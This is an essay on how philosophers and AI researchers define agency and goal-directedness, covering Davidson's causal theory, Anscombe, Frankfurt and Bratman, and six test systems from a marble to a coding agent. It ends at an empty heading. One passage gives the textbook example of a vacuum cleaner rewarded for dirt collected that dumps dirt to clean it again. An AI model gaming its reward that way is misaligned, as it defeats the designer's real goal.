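# Defining agency and goal-directedness in AI systems: from human agency downward, or from simple behaviour upward

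## The question and six test cases

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that can act, rather than something that only undergoes events or passes them on. Nearly everyone who believes in agents counts a normal adult human as one, but philosophers disagree about dogs, bacteria and companies. For software, the question has become practical. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% were exploring or developing "AI agents". What must a system have or do to count as an agent? And do people mean the same thing by the word when they apply it to a bacterium, a chess program and a lawyer?

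In a very wide sense of "agency", even acid has it, because acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes agency in this sense as "virtually everywhere". Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions. That tradition goes back to Aristotle and Hume, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave it its modern form. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces the adjective "agentic" to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it in 1986 for the way people direct and regulate their own conduct.

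### The textbook agent

The noun, as AI researchers use it, has a much lower bar. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators (the parts that produce effects: wheels, a screen, a network connection). They describe what such a thing does with a function. Let P be the set of percepts, the inputs that can reach the system at one moment, let P∗ be the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and let A be the set of available actions. The agent function is then

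f : P∗ → A

which gives one action for every possible history of inputs. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If the latest percept is "left, dirty", the function gives "suck"; if it is "left, clean", the function gives "move right". Even here the full table is enormous, since four possible percepts make 4¹⁰, or about a million, histories of length ten. Nobody stores that. A two-line program produces the same behaviour, and Russell and Norvig keep the two things apart: the function describes the system from outside, and the program is what runs inside it. Very different programs can compute the same function.

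A rational agent, on the same account, takes the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given its percepts so far and its initial knowledge. A designer typically picks the measure. If the designer rewards the vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it sucks up, its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Rewarding it for clean squares instead removes the incentive to dump the dirt.

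This definition excludes very little. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides from the textbook, lists thermostats as agents along with humans and robots. Russell and Norvig say one could even view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when somebody types "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. So a philosopher who denies that a thermostat is an agent doesn't contradict them. The two views conflict only if someone uses the definition to make that division.

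Other researchers did try to answer it. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects definitions from the 1990s onward. Pattie Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment; Franklin and Graesser, after reviewing the field in 1996, as one that senses and acts over time in pursuit of its own agenda; and Stuart Kauffman as one that can act on its own behalf. Barandiaran and colleagues object that most such definitions rely on words (sensing, action, goal) that need explaining as much as "agent" does. A researcher can use these definitions to study the behaviour of something she already takes for an agent, but not to determine whether it is one.

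*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. Foster considers current systems new because they work out courses of action that nobody specified beforehand. He contrasts them with a Kubernetes operator, a program that monitors a cluster of computers and corrects it whenever it drifts from the desired state. The operator runs unattended, but it follows a rule that a developer wrote. It is a thermostat on a larger scale, and Foster's distinction would not make it an agent, although Russell and Norvig's definition would.

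This looseness also affects experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studies how people assign causal responsibility to AI systems. It notes that the field has no agreed definition of agency, adopts one, and then uses "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy is the only component of agency that differs between its scenarios. That is reasonable within the experiment, but readers who take the results to be about agency in general will misread them.

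On 22 May 2026, the Montreal consortium IVADO held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the two groups still disagreed when it ended. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that large language models are not agents in any meaningful sense because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree, with technical indicators such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world.

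### Doing, capacity and goal

When a gust of wind knocks a man over and he gets up, the fall is something that happened to him, but getting up is something he did. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, starts from this contrast. Most people can easily sort everyday examples by it, though sneezes and compulsions are harder to classify. How a movement looks isn't enough to classify it. Chai and Railton compare a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, with a grain of sand that the current tosses about. The two may follow similar paths, but Chai and Railton argue that the best explanation of the larva's path mentions its use of outside input and its own resources to get something done, and that no such explanation fits the sand.

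Having a capacity is also different from using it. An unconscious person can still be an agent, and someone whose arm jerks in a spasm is an agent but not the agent of that movement. Ferrero uses "agency" for the capacity, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for the exercise of that capacity. Here it means the capacity. The distinction matters for software because sitting idle until somebody types a request doesn't by itself show that a program lacks the capacity to act.

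Accounts of agency begin with "the capacity to act", but Ferrero points out that this explains hardly anything, because acting is what needed explaining. "The capacity to make things happen" avoids the circularity but is too broad, since the sun makes sunburn happen and vinegar makes milk curdle. Ferrero declines to offer a better definition at the outset and keeps the phrase as a placeholder for a fuller account.

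The notion of a goal is the obvious candidate to supply this. Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards one outcome from varied starting points and adjusts when something disturbs it. A dog chasing a ball, for example, changes course when the ball bounces. Ferrero takes some purposiveness of this kind to be necessary for agency, but he notes that physical systems drifting towards an equilibrium also seem to persist, as if they were aiming at it. Either something in the dog's outward behaviour distinguishes it from those systems, or the distinction depends on an internal representation of the goal.

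Goals also differ in whom they belong to. An assigned goal is set for a system by a designer or user, whereas a system's own goal is one whose success or failure matters for the system itself. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems (the passenger names the destination, the engineer names the task), while the system is free to choose its sub-goals and plans. The same goal can be of both kinds. A taxi driver, for example, gets the destination from the passenger but also has a stake in arriving.

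### Two routes

The subtractive route begins with the richest case, the full-blooded agency of a normal adult human, which involves planning, knowing what one is doing, acting for reasons and answering for it. A philosopher on this route first says what this agency consists in, most often using the standard theory of action, on which an event is an action when suitable beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. She then removes conditions to reach simpler agents. If she drops the demand for justification, for example, a dog may still qualify, because it might have reasons for chasing someone, as Ferrero says, even though it is not aware of them as reasons and nobody can ask it to defend them. This route appeals because it starts from a case that almost nobody disputes. Its weakness, which Pacherie (2026) discusses in *Agency*, is that starting from intentional agency makes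 it difficult to give a positive account of the more elementary forms, one that describes what a bacterium does and not only what it lacks.

The bottom-up route starts with a criterion that a very simple system could meet, then adds capacities such as memory, planning, learning and language until the description fits a person. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a programme of this sort, which starts from the simplest embodied behaviour and grounds higher-level phenomena in increasingly complex interactions with the environment. The route appeals to researchers partly because they can study behaving systems without first settling the arguments over "representation", "intention" and "mind". Some start with goal-directed behaviour and others with self-maintenance, and the two criteria admit different systems. The risk is that the first criterion is so weak that nearly everything meets it, or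 that the added capacities never amount to human agency. Ferrero raises the second worry about accounts that start from living organisms, saying that they suit simple creatures well but may not explain reasons well.

The choice affects which systems can be shown to be agents. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares an intention-based notion of agency with one from the biological tradition, and argues that only the biological notion can be used to show that groups, or humans coupled with machines, are autonomous agents.

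Talk of starting at the top or the bottom can confuse three questions: which notion is needed to define the other, which kind of agent evolved first, and which kind engineers built first. The two routes are answers to the first question. On Earth simple agents evolved first, and someone taking the subtractive route can accept that. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, follows agency from protocells up to human autonomy, and Chai and Railton suggest how it could have evolved from parts that were not agents, since even a slight ability to reach goals helps a creature survive and reproduce. But this history doesn't settle which notion is needed to define the other. Feathered forelimbs came before wings, yet a palaeontologist has to know what wings do before calling one of those forelimbs an early wing. The order in engineering was also different from the order in evolution.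 Programmers had machines playing chess in the 1950s, while a machine that feeds and rebuilds itself the way a bacterium does is still a research aim.

Researchers must also decide whether to look first at behaviour or at mechanism. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) applies "top down" to definitions by behaviour and "bottom up" to definitions by the mechanisms that generate it. It reasonably objects that if researchers infer agency only from behaviour, then behaviour becomes the de facto marker of agency, even though it can mislead about the inside. Its labels are easily confused with the two routes discussed here, but the distinction is separate from them. A defender of the standard theory who insists on real internal beliefs starts from the human case and looks at mechanism, while someone who defines goal-directedness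 by its outward pattern starts from simple systems and looks at behaviour. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, proposes to examine both the architecture and the behaviour of artificial systems, which either route allows.

### The six cases

Any definition of agency has to be applicable to particular systems, and six are enough for a test. We know much more about the internal workings of some than of others, which matters if a definition refers to internal states.

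A marble released anywhere on the inner wall of a bowl rolls back and forth until it rests at the bottom. If someone flicks it, it settles there again. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl explain its whole path.

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets colder than a set temperature and off when it gets warmer. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes an electrical contact. Engineers know every part of it. They can point to the dial whose position determines the set temperature, and they know that a person chose that position.

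A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient in straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it facing a random new direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration has risen, so it drifts towards the sugar. Biologists know this mechanism well and have identified the receptors, the proteins that carry the signal and the motors that turn the flagella. People still disagree about how to describe it, for instance about whether the chemical trace of recent concentrations amounts to a representation. The bacterium also builds and repairs the parts of this mechanism, and it dies if it goes too long without food.

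The chess engine is one like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself. Chai and Railton recount that it developed a complex model for evaluating positions and came up with entirely novel moves. Its programmers wrote the search through possible continuations and set the objective, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they did not write the evaluation, which is stored in a network of learned numbers. Researchers can inspect every one of these numbers but have only partly worked out which features of a position they track.

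A chatbot answering one prompt runs on what Foster calls a stateless inference engine, which takes in a prompt, returns a response and keeps nothing for the next call. (Chat products that seem to remember feed earlier text back in as part of the prompt.) Within a single answer there is a small loop, because the model produces text piece by piece and each new piece becomes part of the input for the next. The developer has all the parameters and can record every intermediate value, but it is much less clear what those values represent. Chai and Railton describe most current AI systems as essentially token-prediction machines, which predict the next fragment of text, but they also think the layered networks contain higher-order patterns that can work rather like categories. It remains disputed whether anything in the model is a belief or a goal.

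The last case is a coding agent of 2026, though the name doesn't settle whether it is an agent. An engineer gives it a task, and for hours it reads files, runs commands, checks the errors, changes its plan and tries again. Foster describes the general design as a foundation model in a persistent loop of perception, reasoning and action, with tools to act through and a growing store of past results. Developers wrote the loop and can log every command, and the system often writes its plan in readable English. But the underlying model is as hard to interpret as the chatbot's, and we can't assume that the written plan causes the next command. The coding agent and the chatbot may even run on the same model. Distinguishing them would then require a definition that covers the whole system rather than the model alone.

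## Acting intentionally: the full account

The subtractive route starts from an account that philosophers have been developing since the late 1950s. They began with what makes an event an action and went on to plans, self-control and self-knowledge. They disagree about several parts of the account, and some of the parts compete with one another.

### Actions and their descriptions

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) uses spilled coffee to distinguish what a person does from what happens to him. A man may spill his coffee on purpose. He may tip out his cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea. Or someone may jog his hand, in which case the spill isn't his action. In the second case he doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still his action, because it is the same event as tipping out the cup, which he does intentionally.

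So an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, a view Anscombe had already taken in 1957. For example, a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counts one action here with four descriptions. The man acted intentionally under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar", though he did alert the burglar. Alvin Goldman counted four actions instead, and held that alerting the burglar is an action because an intentional action generates it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, the difference in counting matters little. On both views, every action either is intentional or comes from something intentional.

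An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is that man. Whether an event is an action does not depend on how one describes it, so the killing is Hamlet's action under either description.

Philosophers call this the standard conception of action. It also holds that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason; in their early work, Anscombe and Davidson took the two to be the same. On this conception, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally. The conception leaves open what acting for a reason consists in, so a philosopher can accept it while rejecting the best-known theory of acting for a reason.

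### Reasons as causes

That best-known theory is Davidson's, and it is the core of the standard theory of action. Ferrero, in *Intention*, an essay on Davidson, sets out the early version in a form that amounts to this definition. A person S does something, e, intentionally under the description d if and only if

(a) S has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind K,

(b) S believes that e, under the description d, is of kind K, and

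(c) this attitude and this belief cause e in the right way.

In the light switch example, K is the kind of action that illuminates the room, and d is "flipping the switch". Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason. He uses "attitude" broadly, to include urges, tastes, moral principles and a sense of duty. An agent can have such an attitude towards an action without thinking the action worthwhile. For example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and one day give in to it, without ever believing it worth doing. Clauses (a) and (b) therefore justify an action only in the thin sense that, from the agent's point of view, something counted in its favour.

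Clause (c) was the controversial one. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this debate, reports that many of Davidson's contemporaries thought reasons could not be causes of anything. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but nobody can intentionally signal a turn without intending or wanting to signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains the reply that logical connections hold between descriptions. By definition, only exposure to the sun causes sunburn, yet the exposure and the burn are separate things.

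Davidson also had a positive argument. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and thinks he can get one there; he also wants a bottle of cream soda and thinks Gus sells it. Either pair of attitudes would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the haircut was the reason Larry went, and the soda merely a reason he had, because only the wish for a haircut, with the belief that goes with it, caused him to go. Some opponents appeal to counterfactuals instead. They say that Larry would still have gone if Gus had sold no soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair, and they deny that anything causal makes these statements true. It is hard to see what else could, and most philosophers of action have sided with Davidson.

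### The climber and the nephew

The problem lies in the last four words of clause (c). Davidson supplied the hardest case, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. His attitude and belief together caused the movement they would have justified, yet he didn't let go intentionally, and plausibly he didn't act at all.

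In Roderick Chisholm's example, the causal chain goes wrong at a later point. A nephew sets out to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew acts, since he drives the car intentionally, and his intention to kill his uncle causes the death. But he doesn't kill him intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The climber's case is called basic deviance because the chain goes wrong between his mind and his movement. The nephew's is called consequential deviance because the chain goes wrong between his movement and its result.

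A fairly natural repair for the nephew case is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. The nephew had not planned to run his uncle over on the way. The same requirement handles a case in one of Davidson's papers, in which a gunman misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. How close the match must be is a matter of judgement (a gunman who aims at the heart and hits the neck has still killed on purpose), but some vagueness seems tolerable here.

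This doesn't help with the climber, since loosening his hold was the means he had in mind. Requiring that the belief and the desire first produce an intention to let go doesn't help either, because that intention might unnerve him too. However many mental states the theory adds, it still has to explain how the last one causes the movement. Nor can it simply require that the climber be in control of his hands, because an agent's control over his movements is what it is meant to explain.

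Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way, and he later called his own account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory". Ferrero explains that Davidson still kept the causal theory because he held that the laws of rational psychology are not laws of efficient causation, so he had no reason to expect a definition of deviance in purely causal terms. A philosopher who wants to reduce action to causes that involve no agency does need such a definition.

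Later accounts mostly look at what happens during the movement. In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that an action is a movement under guidance, whatever came before it. Kieran Setiya puts the point in terms of desire, which in a genuine action sets off the behaviour and then continues to guide it towards its object. Others, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch on his harness. Someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted in both cases. Alfred Mele proposes that the intention must be the immediate cause of the action, which rules out cases where an attack of nerves comes between the two.

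Sensitivity seems the most promising of these ideas because it is something definite that the climber lacks, but it isn't sufficient on its own. A person's body adjusts its sweating to the heat, and nobody counts that as something she does. The adjustments would also have to serve what she intends, and it is not obvious that anyone can define "serve" here without relying on agency again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action reports no agreed solution, and several philosophers doubt that there is one. The entry also notes that rival theories may have similar problems. The repairs all involve adjustment to disturbance, which is also part of the definition of goal-directed behaviour, so the account of full human action seems to need that simpler notion as one of its parts.

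### Plans

At first Davidson did not treat intentions as separate states of mind. When James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the early theory requires only a favourable attitude towards pleasing her and a belief that going to church will do it. But a man can intend to build a squirrel house and never act on it. His attitudes then cause no action, yet he is plainly in some state of mind. By the 1970s Davidson had accepted this and came to identify the state with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

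Michael Bratman, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1987, argued that this leaves out half of what intentions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a holiday. Somebody with one holiday a year may judge Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable and still intend to go to Daytona Beach, so the intention can't be the judgement. Once she has formed the intention, she can stop deliberating, which matters because her time and attention are limited. She can also make further plans based on it, such as how long to stay and which hotel to book. The intention must be fairly stable, since there's no point in booking a room if she expects to change her mind tomorrow. It must also fit with her other intentions, including intentions to take the necessary means. Desires don't have these functions. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist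 can clean them, and still not set off until she intends to go.

In the early theory, a desire could cause an action long afterwards, but, as Ferrero points out, nothing would guide the person in the meantime. In Bratman's account, the agent's plans provide that guidance.

Sergio Tenenbaum objects that all of this requires no special state of future-directed intention. Every action takes time, even making an omelette. The cook has to buy the milk, melt the butter and break the eggs in a sensible order, and she is under the same rational demands while cooking as she was while planning. If he is right, planning is intentional action on a larger scale. Both sides accept that people organise their conduct over months and years, and most accounts of full-blooded agency include this ability.

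### The agent and her motives

People can also want to have, or to act on, some of their desires and not others. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this distinguishes persons from other agents. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want not to have that desire, or at least not to act on it. A desire about a desire is called a second-order desire. When a person wants to have a desire and wants it to move her, she "identifies" with it, in Frankfurt's term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, it isn't clear whether he meant this account as an extension of the standard theory or as an alternative.

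David Velleman argued in 1992 that the standard theory of action leaves out the agent. If a person can disown any desire that moves her, then the fact that her desire caused a movement doesn't guarantee that she took part in it. He concluded that the theory describes at best a defective kind of action. To fill the gap, he looked for an attitude that nobody can disown and that could therefore play the agent's role, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. (Presumably anyone who asked whether there was good reason to keep this desire would already be acting on it.) Bratman agreed that the standard theory doesn't explain self-governance but thought no such attitude was necessary. In his view, a person's standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons can establish where she stands. A mother might, for example, have a policy of giving her anger no weight when she punishes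 her children. Such policies help to organise a person's life over time, and she can revise them.

Mele defended the standard theory against Velleman. He pointed out that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. A person who acts on a desire she disowns still participates, though in a defective way. The theory was meant to explain intentional action, not human action at its best. Mele seems right. The reluctant smoker finds her lighter, goes outside and shields the flame from the wind, and it would be strange to say that she took no part in this. The dispute affects what we should expect subtraction to produce. If Velleman is right, removing self-governance from the human case leaves a damaged version of human action, while on Mele's view it leaves a simpler kind of action that is complete as it is.

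A more sweeping objection is that if events merely cause other events, nobody does anything. Chisholm and others concluded that the agent herself, and not any event in her, causes the action. Davidson replied by asking whether her causing the action, if it is a further event, is also an action. If it is, it needs explaining as much as the original action did. If it isn't, the account explains agency by a kind of causing that isn't something she does, which is more obscure than agency itself. Most philosophers of action now work with causation by events rather than by agents.

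### Knowing what one is doing

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her example of a man who is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house, and asked again, he says he is poisoning the people inside, because he believes that their deaths will bring world peace. If he answered one of these questions with "I wasn't aware I was doing that", he would not be acting intentionally under the description used in the question. Anscombe therefore holds that a person acts intentionally under a description only if she knows she is doing what it describes.

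Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and thought that people have it without observation. A teacher must look at the board to find out what a pupil is writing, but not to find out what she is writing herself. Anscombe borrowed Aquinas's description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". On the usual reading, this means that the agent's understanding of her action makes it the action it is and sets the standard for it. If the teacher means to write "seven" but writes "eleven", the mistake is in the writing, whereas if an observer reports that she wrote "seven", the mistake is in the report.

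Anscombe's account is the main rival to Davidson's standard theory. Davidson holds that an action is intentional because of what caused it, while Anscombe holds that it is intentional because of an understanding that belongs to the action itself.

Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man isn't at all confident that he is succeeding, but if he is succeeding, he is making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the copies and make up any shortfall, he does know that he is making ten, just as someone can know that she is crossing a street even though she may never reach the other side. If he has only one attempt, they say, success would owe too much to luck to be intentional.

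A case from John Schwenkler is harder to answer. A man is filling a cistern, and he knows that several cisterns in the area are broken, but not which ones. His happens to be intact. He controls what he is doing and fills the cistern intentionally, but he could so easily have been wrong that he doesn't know he is filling it. It therefore seems too strong to require that an agent know what he is doing under every description under which he does it intentionally. Davidson requires only that the agent know what he is doing under at least one description, and the man does know that he is pumping. Sarah Paul goes further in explaining the special knowledge away, suggesting that people infer what they are doing from what they intend, so quickly that they don't notice the inference.

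### Ferrero's list

Ferrero distinguishes two senses of "intentional". In the weak sense, it means little more than purposive, perhaps with a mental representation of the goal. The strong sense involves understanding goals as goals, planning, self-knowledge and the exchange of reasons. Many animals act intentionally in the weak sense, but full-blooded agency requires the strong one. Ferrero gives full-blooded agency nine features in addition to purposiveness.

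1. People carry out complex, long-term plans, often for ends that they could not even conceive of without the capacity to plan.
2. They have a distinctive kind of knowledge of what they are doing and why.
3. They expect one another to have reasons that justify their conduct, can give those reasons on request, and tend to change what they do when the reasons turn out to be bad.
4. They hold one another responsible for what they do intentionally and for its consequences.
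5. They can bear duties, obligations and rights in the full sense, which makes full-blooded agency a precondition of legal and moral personhood.
6. It makes sense to ask whether they have free will.
7. It also makes sense to ask whether they identify with their motives, and whether they are authentic, self-governing and autonomous.
8. Their agency is social, both in what they do together and in the practices through which they explain and justify their conduct.
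9. They can reflect critically, using language and concepts, on their reasons and on their ends as well as their means.

Bratman and Anscombe try to explain features 1 and 2, while Frankfurt, Velleman and Mele disagree about feature 7. The standard theory partly addresses feature 3, but having a belief and a desire that cause one's behaviour is much less than being able to defend that behaviour to somebody else.

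Some of the nine features depend on others, so they can't be removed in just any order. Responsibility depends on the demand for reasons, and a creature with none of the critical capacities in feature 9 could not meet that demand because it would not understand what a reason was. Planning seems easier to separate from the rest. A creature might prepare for winter, and change its preparations when they failed, without owing anyone an explanation.

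## Removing conditions from human agency

Acting may not require everything on Ferrero's list. A philosopher can test this by taking the features away one at a time and asking whether the being that is left can still act. Written out, the method is an argument:

1. Full-blooded agency consists of certain conditions, among them reflection on one's motives, language, consciousness, and beliefs and desires.
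2. Some being acts even though it lacks one of these conditions.
3. So what remains without that condition is still agency.

She then repeats the argument on the remaining conditions. From the second round on, her example has to lack every condition she has already removed, because something that would still be an agent without any single condition might not be one without all of them.

### The wanton

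Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a being that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it. He contrasted two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and struggles against it, without success. The other, the wanton, has never asked himself whether he wants to be moved by it. To be a person in Frankfurt's sense, someone must want some of her desires, and not others, to be the ones she acts on. Merely wanting to have a desire isn't enough. *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and would like to feel the craving to understand it, without wanting it to make her take the drug.

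Frankfurt counted all non-human animals and young children as wantons, but he thought a wanton could be intelligent. A wanton addict can work out where to buy the drug, save up for it and avoid the police. He does these things, rather than having them merely happen to him, so acting doesn't require endorsing one's motives.

Velleman would say that a wanton, an agent that doesn't take sides among its desires, has a defective kind of agency. But he starts from people who disown a desire that moves them, and a wanton disowns none of its desires. A dog that can't take sides among its desires isn't defective, because this isn't something a dog ought to be able to do.

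The addict still has reasons he could state. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, describes a cat that doesn't. The hungry cat is stalking a pigeon when she notices a large dog nearby. She gives up, lies down in the sun and watches for the dog to move away. O'Brien supposes that fear turns her round, and that she can't judge the dog to be a reason for retreating or see that she has more than one option. A hungry child reaching for an apple, by contrast, can recognise reasons as reasons and choose between options. When her friend protests, she thinks it would be wrong to take the apple, considers what to do and decides to leave it. The cat lacks these abilities, but stalking is still something she does, so agency doesn't require them.

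### Animals without language

Davidson would have stopped removing conditions here. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. If he is right, the cat can't act intentionally under the standard theory, so under the standard conception she doesn't act at all.

Davidson took his example from Norman Malcolm, and the blog Notes from the Wired retells it. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and paws at the trunk of the oak. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson replied that each belief presupposes many others, and that it seems impossible to say which ones the dog has. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? This is a good question, but it may only show that English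 sentences describe a dog's beliefs badly.

Davidson's other argument is that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false. Someone who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, and Davidson took surprise to involve the thought that one's earlier belief was mistaken. That thought requires the concept of a belief, which he thought only speakers could have. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Adina Roskies points out that he sometimes seems to require a full concept of belief and sometimes only a concept of objectivity. She finds that the full concept isn't needed for one of his later arguments, which says that thoughts get determinate content only when two creatures interact with each other and with the same things. A commentary, *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, suggests that rational agents may need the concept of belief for reflection, because they have to justify what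 they do, but not for having beliefs. That seems right, and it would make Davidson's requirement one of the conditions that the cat example has already shown to be unnecessary.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff offer a different test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that we may ascribe mental representations to an animal when this best explains its behaviour. Malcolm's dog does well on this test. No cat is in the oak, so an explanation of his barking has to mention that he takes one to be there. But the test can also count against an animal, since Kim Sterelny points out that a drive, a more basic mechanism that needn't represent anything, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire does. It also matters whether the animal can combine what it represents, for instance by putting "the cat is in the oak" together with "the oak's branches reach the roof" and running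 to the far side of the house. So the answer will vary from species to species, but Davidson's general ban looks too strong.

### Acting without consciousness

Conscious deliberation is an easy condition to remove. An experienced driver changing gear and a jazz musician answering a phrase are both acting, though neither thinks it through. Defenders of the standard theory agree that beliefs and desires can cause an action without the agent considering them. They say that much of the action's detail comes from motor schemata, patterns of movement that run automatically in the service of her goals. An agent may not even be aware of the desire that moves her. Frankfurt allowed that someone can want something without feeling anything at the prospect of it and without knowing that he wants it.

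But the driver and the musician are awake and have experiences, so they don't show that a being with no experience at all could act. Sleepwalking doesn't show that such a being couldn't act, either. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that judges don't attribute the harm a sleepwalker causes to his free will. But a sleepwalker is also cut off from much of what he believes and values, so we can't tell from his case whether the missing consciousness or the missing control makes the difference.

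A clean test would need a being that lacked only experience. David Chalmers imagined one, the philosophical zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It would flip the light switch and, if asked why, say that the room was dark. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can say that the zombie believes the room is dark and acts on that belief. Someone who thinks that real desire requires feeling will say that it only behaves as if it were acting. The example can't settle whether agency requires experience, because each side applies its own theory of mind to it.

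The same split came up at the Montreal symposium. In Facal's report, Patricia Gautrin observed that if agency requires experience, even highly sophisticated AI systems may lack genuine moral agency, and she contrasted this with functionalist accounts, on which such systems could be moral agents. Tegan Maharaj said that the forms of agency that matter for governance and safety don't require consciousness. She may well be right, since a regulator needs to know what a system will do. But a philosopher who thinks that only conscious beings act could accept her claim, because it is about what regulators should look for. Removing consciousness from the list of conditions means relying on a theory of the mind rather than on an example everyone accepts.

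### Frankfurt's spider

The next condition to remove is having beliefs and desires with propositional content, meaning content that a that-clause can state, such as "that the room is dark". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of a spider walking across a table, the spider directly controls the movements of its legs, which are directed at taking it from one place to another. If a child picks up the spider and bends its legs, the legs move but the spider isn't walking. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt argued that the same contrast exists between a person raising her arm and her arm being pushed up, and that no account of this contrast can therefore rely on concepts that don't apply to spiders.

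*Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs the reasoning in steps. Spiders act, and things also merely happen to them. The contrast between the two is the same in humans. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in spiders. Therefore it can't explain it in humans either.

Spiders may have intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, another set of slides, discusses *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. It also quotes Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions, although many animals without such intentions control their behaviour flexibly. So *Portia* may well have an intention in Ferrero's weak sense, a representation of a goal that guides its movements. In that case, the example removes concepts from the list of conditions, but not representation.

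The last step also doesn't follow. Birds and bats both fly, and the contrast between flying and falling is the same for both. Yet a good explanation of how birds fly can mention feathers, which bats don't have. Similarly, intentions could be what makes a human movement an action even if something else makes a spider's movement an action. It does follow that intention isn't part of what acting is in general, just as feathers aren't part of what flying is. This weaker conclusion is enough to justify removing intention from the conditions for agency.

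Frankfurt described action as movement under guidance, partly to criticise the standard theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, however, several defenders of that theory think it can explain guidance too. Some later philosophers have tried to define guidance without treating psychological states as causes, so as to cover habitual and automatic actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews these versions, finds problems with all of them and recommends returning to Anscombe. The difficulty, as with sweating, is telling whether the guidance comes from the creature or from a mechanism inside it.

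### Are the premises true?

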